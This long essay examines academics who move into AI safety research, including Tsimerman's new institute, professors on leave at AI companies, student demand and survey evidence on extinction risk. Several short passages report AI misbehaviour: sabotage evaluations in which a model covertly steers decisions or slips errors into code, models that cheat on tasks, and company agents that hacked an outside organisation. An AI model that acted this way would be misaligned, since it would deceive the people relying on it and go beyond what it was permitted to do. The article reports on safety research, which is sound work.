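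In the second week of September, Tsimerman and Critch announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), with Tsimerman as its scientific director. Jackson writes in an interview for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* ("I am afraid for our safety"), that Tsimerman founded the institute instead of joining OpenAI.

News reports of the institute's launch do not explain why his plans changed. In late August he apparently still planned to join OpenAI. *AI Skeptics* (2026), a post on the blog mathbabe, introduced a podcast with him on 26 August about his decision to move there, although the recording may be older. A $10 million grant usually takes longer than two weeks to arrange, so he was probably discussing the institute while he still expected to take the job.

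One possible reason is OpenAI's safety record. In July the company disclosed that its agents had hacked an outside organisation, but he still appeared to be going after that disclosure.

Alternatively, an institute may have suited his aims better. The day after the ceremony, he told Understanding AI that he was using his publicity to direct as many people as he could into AI safety. An institute can bring in dozens of researchers, whereas at OpenAI he would have been one more. This explanation fits what he did next, but it is a guess.

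It is also unclear whether he gave up his professorship. BetaKit reported that he was "leaving the university", and mathbabe wrote that he had decided to leave his post. Cohen reported that he was taking leave, as did Hemmadi (2026) in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. Leave is more likely, because Be Giant and Jackson both still called him a Toronto professor after he announced the institute, and "leaving" may just have been loose wording for a move to California. Nobody has reported how long the leave lasts, or whether the university had to approve a new arrangement when he changed employer.

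### A semester at the institute

MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, where they would learn from people who build the most advanced models, according to Hemmadi. The first full research semester starts in January 2027. Jackson instead writes that the institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other subjects. Both accounts could be true if some people come for a semester and others stay. The difference matters to a professor deciding whether to apply, because an ordinary sabbatical can cover a semester but not a permanent job.

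The launch reports name only the two founders and do not say what visitors will earn or whether their universities will keep paying them. The initial $10 million comes from Coefficient Giving, and the institute is looking for more funders. If each visitor cost $150,000 a semester, including pay, housing and travel, a full group of 30 would cost $4.5 million, and the initial funding would last about two semesters.

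Daily life at the institute will resemble that of a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. Visitors will start with existing theories, and Tsimerman told Be Giant that he wants to bring them up to speed quickly. When speed matters, the institute will skip peer review and publish lecture notes or blog posts. He said the institute was not interested in credit and would be "thrilled to be scooped". Giving up credit is easier for a Fields medallist than for an associate professor who still needs a promotion, because a department may not count lecture notes as research.

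In November 2026, Tsimerman (2026) made the public case for this kind of research in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, arguing that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundation precisely and reproducibly. He has told Be Giant that he wants to understand how to look at the numbers inside a neural network and work out what it has learned and how it makes decisions. Grosse and Murfet work on parts of the same problem. The institute has a research question and a way to recruit people, but no results yet.

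Universities offer similar programmes on a smaller scale. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* lasted six weeks in late 2025. Tsimerman's city has the Fields Centre for Mathematical AI, which studies both how mathematics can make AI safer and how AI can help mathematicians, according to the Fields Institute's *Introducing the Fields Centre for Mathematical AI*. MAISI's advantage over both is that it is close to the companies and to many safety organisations. Tsimerman has said that MAISI will work with OpenAI and other laboratories, so he has kept some of the contact with engineers that first drew him to a company.

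An academic can find out in a semester whether their methods apply to any safety problem, but redirecting a research programme probably takes longer, since even the scientists with HHMI funding needed four or five years to outperform their peers.

### Boaz Barak, David Duvenaud and Samuel Bowman

Three computer scientists who went to companies before Tsimerman's announcement show how differently such arrangements can develop.

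Boaz Barak is a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard who worked on cryptography and computational complexity, and later on the theory of deep learning. He joined OpenAI in early 2024 while on leave. He helped develop deliberative alignment, a training method in which a model learns the text of its safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. He also worked on "confessions", in which a model answers and then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards that account only for honesty, so a model that cheated on a task can report this without losing reward for the task. In autumn 2025 Barak taught a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard while still working at OpenAI.

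Barak's work at OpenAI is further from his old methods than Aaronson's watermark was from Aaronson's. His work on confessions and deliberative alignment depends on training large models and measuring their behavior, which a theorist could hardly have attempted alone.

David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor at Toronto, was known for neural networks that treat computation as a continuous process. He went to Anthropic in 2023 and led a team that tested models for dangerous behaviour. Its *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024) describes tests of whether a model could undermine the people relying on it. In one test, people made a business decision with help from a model secretly trying to steer them toward the wrong choice. In another, a model tried to insert errors into code unnoticed. The team concluded that simple precautions were enough for the models of that time, but that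 stronger models would probably need more realistic tests and stricter precautions.

Duvenaud was back in Toronto by early 2025. He then co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power, because economies and governments would slowly stop needing human workers and voters. Unlike his work at the company, this research didn't require the company's models.

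Samuel Bowman was an associate professor at New York University who built widely used tests of how well programs understand language. He went to Anthropic for a sabbatical year in 2022 and stayed. An early experiment there was on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. People answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and did better than they or the chatbot did alone. In 2025 he led Anthropic's side of an exercise that no university group could have arranged, in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published the results.

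| Professor | Arrangement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | Two years' leave at OpenAI, mostly from home | Back in Texas in 2024, with a new safety group |
| Boaz Barak | Leave, then a double post | Teaching at Harvard and working at OpenAI in late 2025 |
| David Duvenaud | Leave at Anthropic | Back in Toronto by early 2025 |
| Samuel Bowman | Sabbatical, then extended leave | Still at Anthropic in 2025 |
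| Daniel Murfet | Resignation | Directing research at Timaeus from early 2025 |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Leave, according to most reports | Directing MAISI from September 2026 |

These six are all prominent, and a professor who spent a disappointing year at a company and then returned to their university without publicity would be much harder to find.

### The value of a post to return to

For most of these academics, tenure mattered partly because it gave them a job to return to. In an invented example, a professor with 20 years left produces one unit of research a year. At a company, the professor has a 30% chance of producing two units a year for all 20 years, and a 70% chance of producing nothing for two years and then having to do something else. A professor who has resigned might then find only a worse job, producing half a unit a year. The expected total is 18.3 units, less than the 20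 from staying at the university. A professor on leave can return to the old post and produce one unit a year, which raises the expected total to 24.6.

The example also suggests why it matters little whether Tsimerman resigned. A Fields medallist could presumably get another professorship almost anywhere, whereas an associate professor in a crowded field who resigns may never get another.

The right to return is useful only if the professor finds out in time whether the move has worked. Universities rarely hold a post open indefinitely, and someone who needs four years to learn a new subject may have to decide after two. Returning also gets harder over time, even when the university allows it, because students graduate, grants lapse and the professor gets used to the company's computing resources and pay. Bowman's sabbatical turned into a stay of years, with no publicly known point at which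 he had to choose.

Tenure helps professors who want to try a company mainly by giving them a post to return to. Those who stay and redirect a university group benefit more directly from job security, as Russell did when he changed his group's subject without risking his post. Tenure also gives Barak a place to teach safety that does not depend on OpenAI.

### What departments and students lose

A professor on unpaid leave saves the department a salary, but the department usually can't appoint a permanent replacement while it holds the post open. It can hire a temporary lecturer for the professor's courses, but finding a replacement supervisor is much harder, because a student halfway through a doctorate needs someone who knows the thesis. A two-year absence can cover the whole period when that student writes up the work and looks for a job. Some professors limit the disruption by keeping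 part of their time for students, as Aaronson did.

Mathematics departments may soon face this more often. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum post by a mathematician, reports that senior researchers are leaving for AI companies. It adds that colleagues who used to meet talk of AI catastrophe with disbelief now ask what they should do, and that the author has no good answer. This is one person's impression, and those who join a company to improve its AI's mathematical abilities are not working on safety.

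Departments can also gain. Barak's students learned about safety from someone working on it at a company, and Duvenaud brought back model-testing experience that few universities could have given him. Whether the gain outweighs the loss probably depends on whether the professor returns, and students cannot know that when they choose a supervisor.

In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how their profession should adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends flexible leave and joint appointments to help faculty and students move between universities and other employers. It also recommends partnerships with industry and government that would advance AI safety, among other aims, and put people first, particularly trainees. A joint appointment does not by itself give students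 more of a professor's time.

Another proposal from the summit was for hiring and promotion to count exposition, new questions and contributions to shared projects as well as theorems, which have long been the main basis for judging mathematicians in their departments. This could help professors who come back, since a semester spent writing lecture notes at MAISI could then count toward promotion.

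### What company researchers may publish

University professors normally decide when their papers are ready, while company researchers need approval from reviewers such as OpenAI's legal and communications staff.

Companies conduct these reviews for both safety and commercial reasons. A paper that explains how to defeat a safeguard could help attackers, and one that describes a training method could help competitors. When a company withholds a result, outsiders often can't tell which reason applied.

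Barak, Duvenaud and Bowman all published substantial work while at companies, including evidence that their employers' models could misbehave. Company rules therefore allow some unwelcome findings to be published. However, the published papers are a biased sample because they include only work that passed review.

Employees can also criticise their industry in public. In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for ways to pause or slow AI development in the United States, and Tsimerman welcomed it while he was still planning to join OpenAI. After resigning from OpenAI, where he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, David Robinson argued in an essay that October that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". He blamed a culture of rushing from one launch to the next, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports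 quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had recently abandoned a new model because of problems found in safety tests and stopped training its most advanced ones, which is some evidence that safety staff can affect what a company does.

This influence is the best argument for working inside a company. A professor who finds a fault in a model from outside can publish it and hope that someone responds, while an employee may be able to get it fixed before release. But if the company decides not to fix it, the employee has less freedom to tell the public. MAISI's visitors won't have an employer reviewing their work, but anyone who wants to test a theory on an unreleased model will still need a company's permission, and may have to accept its conditions on what they publish.

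## Student demand as a reason for faculty to change topic

Professors depend on doctoral students for much of their research. Strong applicants often have offers from several departments, and they choose partly by what a supervisor will let them study. If many of them want to work on AI safety, a professor who refuses to supervise it may have to take weaker students or leave places empty. Some professors may have taken up the subject for this reason.

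### When it pays to say yes

In an invented example, a professor can take one new student a year. The best applicant will come only to work on safety, and would produce one unit of research a year under an expert in the field. The professor doesn't know the subject, so the student would produce 0.8 units. The next applicant would work on the professor's current topic and produce 0.7 units. The professor gets more research by taking the safety student, but would get more from the second applicant if that applicant could produce 0.9.

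Student demand should put little pressure on famous professors, whose tenth-best applicant may be almost as good as the first, and hardly any on a mathematician who works alone. It should put the most pressure on professors who see only one or two excellent applicants a year.

Any change would also be slow. If a professor with a group of six admitted one student a year and let each new student work on safety, half the group would be working on it after three years, even if the professor's own interests had not changed. But the professor would have learned some of the literature by reading those students' drafts, and so would already have done part of the work of switching.

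### How to tell student demand from other causes

Students and professors may both be reacting to new models or new money. Professors can also create the demand themselves, by teaching a course that gets students interested. These explanations predict different things:

| Main cause | What should come first | Which professors should move most |
|---|---|---|
| Student demand | More applicants asking for safety, in some departments earlier than in others | Those who need doctoral students and struggle to recruit good ones |
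| Professors' own interest | A professor's paper, talk or course | Those who worry about AI, however easily they recruit |
| New models | A release such as ChatGPT, which reaches every department at once | Those whose old problems the models have solved or changed |
| Money | A grant programme | Those who are short of other funding |

Students can change topic faster than professors, so they might move first even if both groups were reacting to ChatGPT. Timing alone therefore can't show whether student demand led faculty to change topic.

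A better test would compare similar professors who made offers to the same applicant, where the applicant wanted to work on safety. Applicants often choose between such offers for reasons unrelated to research, such as where a partner lives. If the professors who got the students later published more on safety than those who didn't, even in papers without those students, that would be good evidence that students change what professors work on. Nobody seems to have run this test, so the evidence consists of personal accounts and rough counts.

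### What researchers have seen

David Krueger, the Montreal professor, recalls a phase around 2020 when students wanted to work on alignment and their professors called it a waste of time. He heard this about half a dozen times at every AI conference he went to, and had seen the same pattern among students and professors in the early days of deep learning.

In Krueger's account, students became interested in AI safety before professors did, as the student-demand explanation requires. But the account also suggests that student interest was not enough, since the professors he describes were still refusing to supervise such work. Krueger thinks the field changed its mind because alignment methods turned out to be useful for making language models do what people asked. That usefulness had commercial value and gave both students and professors a reason to take up the subject. The students who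 sought Krueger out were also probably more frustrated than most, because those with willing supervisors had less reason to complain.

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". If so, professors who offer to supervise safety research can easily find students. For student demand to explain why faculty change topic, it must also be true that professors who refuse go without good students, which doesn't follow from her remarks.

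*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the history of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. Researchers in language processing had studied the insides of their models since at least 2016. From about 2021, a second community began working in the same area, many of its members drawn by worries about existential risk. Until mid-2023, this community mostly shared its work on blogs, forums and chat servers. More and more of the established researchers then began to call their own work "mechanistic" too.

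Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why faculty change topic with a joke: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The pizza refers to student societies at elite universities that discuss existential risk over meals. They also cite Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who found that pre-doctoral researchers were most excited about mechanistic interpretability.

Saphra and Wiegreffe give demand for supervisors as only one reason for the change, alongside millions of dollars in charitable grants. They argue that the newcomers' goals and methods continued what language researchers were already doing. So the change was partly in the label, and a professor could attract these students without changing much except the title of a paper. Relabelled work in grant applications poses the same problem.

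### Aaronson and his former student

Scott Aaronson is the clearest case of a professor who followed a student into AI safety. He taught Paul Christiano as an undergraduate at MIT. Christiano's course project grew into their joint paper on quantum money, which the laws of physics would protect from counterfeiting. Christiano then did a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley with Aaronson's former adviser, while working part-time on AI safety. He later left quantum computing for safety and helped start the safety group at OpenAI.

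Christiano also brought ideas from complexity theory into AI safety, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can decide who is right. When Aaronson announced his leave in 2022, he wrote that he was following his student, although students traditionally follow their professors.

Aaronson's move to AI safety is good evidence that a student can influence a teacher's choice of topic, but not that student demand can. Christiano had left MIT years earlier and was not deciding whether to join Aaronson's group. He influenced Aaronson by showing that Aaronson's kind of mathematics could apply to safety. GPT-3 and an approach from Jan Leike also played a part.

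Aaronson's current students were, if anything, a reason for him not to change topic. When a reader asked whether he would still teach his course on quantum information, he said no, and added that the students who were counting on it had made him hesitate more than anything else.

### Applications to MATS

The most quoted figure on student interest comes from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors for about ten weeks. Transformer reported that applications had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, the first round with open applications took 31 fellows, about a third of those who applied, so it probably had about 94 applicants. Longterm Wiki, a compiled reference site and a weaker source, gives 461 for the following summer. The later figures come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, which counts completed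 applications.

| Summer | Applications | Compared with the summer before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 94 | |
| 2023 | 461 | 4.9 times |
| 2024 | 1,184 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 1,454 | 1.2 times |
| 2026 | 2,210 | 1.5 times |

Total applications rose about fifteenfold from 2022 to 2025, which is close to Transformer's figure given that the starting number is rough. But most of that growth came in the first two years, when the programme was new and little known. From 2024 to 2026, applications slightly less than doubled. Ryan Kidd of MATS, in *AI safety undervalues founders*, put the growth rate at 1.8 times a year, or about sixfold over three years.

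The number of mentors at MATS has grown faster than the number of fellows. The programme had 60 fellows and 15 mentors in summer 2023 (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, 2023) and 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026 (MATS, *Summer 2026*). This could mean that experienced researchers are responding to demand, but many of the mentors work at companies, non-profits and government institutes, so the growth is weak evidence about professors.

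MATS applications are a poor measure of demand for doctoral study. Only 30% of the summer 2023 scholars were students of any kind. The programme offers a stipend, housing and contact with possible employers, and someone who gets a job at an AI company after ten weeks may decide not to do a doctorate. MATS applications could therefore rise while fewer people look for a professor to supervise them.

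Figures from graduate admissions would be much more useful, but universities don't seem to publish how many doctoral applicants ask to work on AI safety, or how many turn down a place because nobody will supervise it. Some departments probably have the information in their files, since applicants usually describe the research they want to do and often name the professors they hope to work with. A university could count these requests each year and compare them with what its professors later published.

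### The Princeton grant

In a rare case at Princeton, a funder paid for students to change topic within an existing group. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over four years for course development, teaching and research by Elad Hazan's doctoral students Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen. The grant was meant to help them explore moving from optimization algorithms to AI alignment. If each student costs $80,000 a year, as assumed earlier for the 2015 grants, the grant would cover a little over three-quarters of their costs for the four years.

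A grant like this lets students try the new subject without using money meant for the old one, which removes one reason for a professor to say no. The professor also finds out whether the new subject suits the group.

The grant helped pay for teaching. Hazan ran a seminar on the risks of AI and how to reduce them, with Chen and Sun as teaching assistants, according to Princeton's *AI Safety & Alignment*. The seminar covered alignment algorithms, the economic effects of AI and criticism of the idea of AI risk itself. By spring 2025 another professor, Peter Henderson, was teaching a course with the same title and a very similar description (Princeton's *AI Safety & Alignment* (2025)). Chen and Sun's work on the seminar is not evidence that either student changed thesis topic.

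It is also unclear whether the students led Hazan to AI safety or he led them. In his Future of Life Institute profile, Hazan says he cares about existential safety for the reasons in William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for giving great weight to future generations. He wants to apply regret minimization to alignment. Regret is the gap between what a learner loses over many rounds and what it would have lost by sticking to the best single choice. This is close to his work on optimization, so he had both a personal motive and a suitable method. Open Philanthropy also had its own reasons for wanting all three to move into the field.

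### Courses and student groups

Several universities now teach AI safety, and some have had to manage demand for places. Boaz Barak required students at Harvard and MIT to submit a homework assignment before they could apply for a seat in his autumn 2025 course (*AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, 2025). Stanford (2024) asked anyone who wanted to sit in on its course to contact the instructor first, so that the class would fit in its room. MIT's *AI Alignment* combines computer science with political theory and is open to all students.

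These rules are weak evidence of demand. An entry assignment also keeps out students who lack the mathematics, and many popular courses limit visitors. Enrolment figures over several years would be better evidence, especially if compared with those for other advanced machine learning courses.

A professor's interest can also come first, as it did with Barak's course. He had joined OpenAI to work on safety more than a year before he taught the course, so its students can't have caused his move. They may affect what he does next, and they may also take their interest to other supervisors at Harvard and MIT.

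Student groups can put pressure on professors more directly, because students can start them without a professor. Princeton AI Alignment, for example, encourages students and researchers at the university to contribute to AI safety. Hazan listed the group among the resources for his seminar, so he knew of it by then. But a group is most likely to form where students and professors are already interested, so it is hard to attribute what the professors do later to the group.

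### Tsimerman's policy on students

Jacob Tsimerman stopped accepting graduate students because he feared that a conventional project would prepare them for a career in mathematics that might not exist, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He said he did not know what to do with a mathematics student "who's not very AI motivated", which suggests he would still have considered one who was. Globes (2026), in a Hebrew translation of the Wall Street Journal's profile, likewise reports that he stopped supervising students who did not work on AI.

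One professor announced his move to OpenAI when his last doctoral students were about to finish, which made it a natural time for a change. A professor with several students in the middle of their theses would have found it harder to leave. Existing students can therefore keep a professor on the old topic, whatever new applicants want to study.

A policy like Tsimerman's could also mislead anyone who studies student demand from publication records. If a professor accepts only students interested in AI, the group's papers will move toward AI, with students as first authors. The record would look the same if the students had led the group into the new subject.

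One of Tsimerman's former students had already joined Anthropic, where he announced that one of the company's models had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem that had been open for 87 years. His path resembles Christiano's, but nobody has reported that the student influenced Tsimerman's decision.

### Students whose adviser is new to the subject

A professor who agrees to supervise AI safety research because a student wants to do it may know less about the subject than the student does. The student then gets less of the guidance an adviser normally provides, such as which problems are worth three years of work and which results others have already published.

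An adviser from optimization or number theory might not know the known flaws in interpretability methods, and the student could find out only when a reviewer rejects the paper. One such method is the probe, a small program that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the numbers inside a language model. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time on a trained model and 88% of the time on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Most of the success then comes from the probe itself, so the 90% is weak evidence that the trained model represents nouns. Language researchers had found by 2019 that many probing results had this kind of flaw, but Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how many newcomers to interpretability did not know this literature.

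The student may also have a harder time finding a job. An adviser who is unknown in AI safety can write about the student's ability, but can't compare the student with others in the field or make introductions to many employers.

The topic may also go out of fashion before the student finishes. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that safety researchers might turn away from mechanistic interpretability and take some of its funding with them. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work on the subject, according to Transformer. A professor with long experience of the field might help a student judge whether this matters for their thesis, but one who took up the subject to attract students might change topic again when applicants' interests change.

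The usual remedy is co-supervision by a second adviser who already works on safety. The professor can check the proofs or the statistics, while the second adviser knows the literature and can stop a bad project early. The professor also learns by sitting in on the discussions and may be able to supervise the next student alone.

The second adviser can come from outside the student's university. About 10% of the MATS scholars in summer 2023, or six people, were partway through a doctorate. The programme lasts ten weeks, with an optional extension of six to twelve months for some participants, according to *Apply to MATS 8.0*. That is long enough to start a project with expert help, but a student may need advice for several years afterwards.

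In co-supervision, the two advisers can want different things from a thesis, and a mentor at a company may need permission to publish results that the student has to include. The mentor also has no duty to the student after changing jobs. Experienced safety researchers have limited time, so they can't act as second adviser to every student whose professor is new to the field. Before accepting a place, students can partly protect themselves by asking who else will read their work and whether that person has agreed to do it until they graduate.

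## How colleagues receive professors who warn of catastrophe

A professor who says publicly that AI could wipe out humanity risks three reactions from colleagues. They may think the professor is wrong, which happens to every academic. They may decide the professor isn't serious and leave the argument unchecked. They may also withhold grants, posts or collaboration. All of this can happen to a professor who hasn't changed topic, so it is separate from the drop in citations that tends to follow a change of field.

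Disagreement is easy to document because critics publish it. Several researchers have also described ridicule or suspicion. There appears to be no published case of a university dismissing a professor, or a funder turning one down, over a warning about extinction, though researchers report fearing that this could happen.

### Taboo and fear for careers

David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that human extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that "researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it".

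*Diary of a Doomer 12 years arguing about AI risk part 1* describes starting a master's degree in deep learning in Montreal in 2013 and wondering whether the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had never thought about it. Most had never thought about it. *Diary of a Doomer 12 years arguing about AI risk part 2* says that open mockery later gave way to polite dismissal. Bengio, for example, went from treating the concern as nonsense to accepting that a few people should study it while everyone else worked on more pressing problems.

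Krueger's testimony to MPs is good evidence that he met with ridicule, but weaker evidence about other people's careers. He did not mention anyone who had lost a post. He says he has raised the subject at every chance for over a decade, and he still became a professor, first at Cambridge and then in Montreal, so speaking out did not always end a career. However, researchers who left the field after a bad reception are unlikely to appear before a parliamentary committee. Krueger is also an advocate. He runs Evitable, a non-profit that works on AI's risks to society, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

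Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that academics felt the kind of suspicion they would feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". People who feel this way are unlikely to read a professor's argument closely, so they may dismiss it without having found a mistake.

Fear can keep people quiet even if no university punishes anyone. In one survey, 4% of American faculty reported discipline or threats over their research or public writing. That suggests punishment is uncommon, but the survey covered every subject, and it would not record a colleague's decision not to write a joint grant proposal.

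### What researchers believe

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine learning researchers about the future of AI since 2016. Its October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results. Each respondent received one of three similar questions about extinction, selected at random. The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

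These estimates are rough. Some respondents got a narrower question about the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Of these, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, compared with 47% for the broader question. The gap may be due to chance, but the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it.

AI Impacts ran the next round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to the broad question had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

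The table sets these two rounds beside three earlier surveys that Grace and colleagues summarise.

| Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 524 of 2,652 machine learning authors (20%) | Chance that very capable AI turns out extremely badly | Median 2% |
| 2022 | 327 of 6,323 language researchers (5%) | Could AI plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
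| 2023 | 216 computer science professors | Where will we land with AI in the end? | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |
| October 2023 | 1,321 AI authors | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | AI authors, with 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations (10%) | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

Low response rates could distort these results. If the people who ignored the December 2024 invitation were half as likely as respondents to put the risk at 10% or more, the true share would be about 28%, not 51%. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most groups they checked responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance that the mix of groups wasn't skewed, but it doesn't rule out that worried researchers within each group were more likely to reply. The later round probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish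 less at the six venues.

A self-selected audience can be far more alarmed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard, and their mean answer before the talk was 50.5%.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

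The surveys suggest that many researchers agree with a professor who thinks extinction is a real possibility, but far fewer treat it as the most important problem. Stuart Russell worries that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. About 70% wanted society to give safety research higher priority, though many apparently expected other people to do it. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

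### How silence can mislead

Suppose ten of the 20 professors in a department privately put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. Each would say so in public if five colleagues did, but none has heard a colleague mention it. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, each of the ten concludes that they are alone and says nothing, which reinforces that belief in the other nine.

The ten would learn from a survey that half the department agrees with them, but not which half, or whether the others had read the results. They need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the figure, knows that the others know it, and so on. A signed statement can provide it. An organiser can approach people privately and publish all the names on the same day, so that nobody has to go first.

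It is hard to prove whether AI researchers were in this position. The best evidence would come from asking researchers both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. The closest question in the 2023 survey was how far people's concerns about AI's future risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". But they may have been thinking of the public rather than their colleagues.

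Silence can also mean disagreement. Chris Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, has argued that a large, quiet majority of the AI community builds useful software and doesn't share the views of those who talk about extinction. He has a point if sharing those views means making extinction a priority, since only 3% named it as their main concern. But if it means putting the chance of extinction at one in ten or more, the December 2024 survey found no such majority among its respondents.

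What people say in public can also differ from what they say in private. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things for the press "to sound sensible" but tell him privately that they are afraid. His post appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). This is one person's account of two companies, where staff have commercial reasons to be careful. It may not describe universities, because professors have fewer such reasons.

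### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

Krueger initiated the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to discuss the most severe risks and to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously.

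The May sentence was easier to sign than the open letter Bengio had signed that March, because the letter called for a six-month pause and the sentence proposed no policy. A researcher who thought a pause was unwise, or that the danger was 40 years away, could still sign it. So could the heads of the companies building the systems, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the day it was released.

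Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Dragan, Scott Aaronson and Jacob Tsimerman signed the statement. Some signatories, such as Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Martin Hellman, a cryptographer, were professors emeritus and had little to fear from colleagues. But at least four were assistant professors, at Princeton, Stanford, Tsinghua and Edinburgh. Either they did not expect signing to hurt their careers, or they thought it worth the risk. Comparing their later grants and promotions with those of similar colleagues who did not sign would be a fair test of whether speaking out harms an academic's career, though four people are too few for a firm answer.

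The statement seems to have revealed existing concern more than it created new concern. In summer 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely they thought an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction was. The mean answer was 14%, and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. When AI Impacts asked the same question in October 2023, five months after the statement, those figures had fallen to 9% and 38%. The 2022 survey was smaller and covered only two conferences, but researchers from the venues added in 2023 held similar opinions.

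Politicians' tone changed in the spring of 2023. In April, Krueger's *Facing AI extinction* (2023) described how the White House press secretary could not stop laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone. By June, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* cited an American research plan that called for work on existential risk, and a reply from the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that his government was looking at the issue "very carefully". The Center had published its statement on AI risk and had an interest in the statement's success.

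Some colleagues were still unimpressed by the warning, despite the famous names behind it. At a conference in Toronto that June, Sara Hooker, who led the research group Cohere for AI, said she hoped the field could have "a more serious discussion" (Brownell, 2023, *Cohere for AI head urges 'a more serious discussion' on AI risk*).

### Geoffrey Hinton's warning

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, at 75, and began to warn about AI in interviews and lectures, but he did not start a new research programme. He was already an emeritus professor at Toronto, so he had no promotion to seek and no large group to redirect. After leaving Google, he also no longer had to worry about embarrassing an employer.

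Hinton had very little to lose in grants or posts when he spoke out, because of his age and retirement. He won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, more than a year later, so it could not have protected him at the time.

Hinton's eminence did not stop colleagues from thinking he was wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate as about 50%.

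Colleagues probably took him more seriously because he was eminent. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher who rejects the extinction argument, wrote that he felt obliged to keep an open mind because he highly regards some of the people who accept it. An unknown researcher with the same argument might have got no reply. Seniority had little effect on researchers' estimates in the 2023 survey, so older scientists do not seem more alarmed than younger ones. If most of the researchers known for these warnings are senior, that may be because senior people risk less by speaking out, or because journalists prefer to quote famous people.

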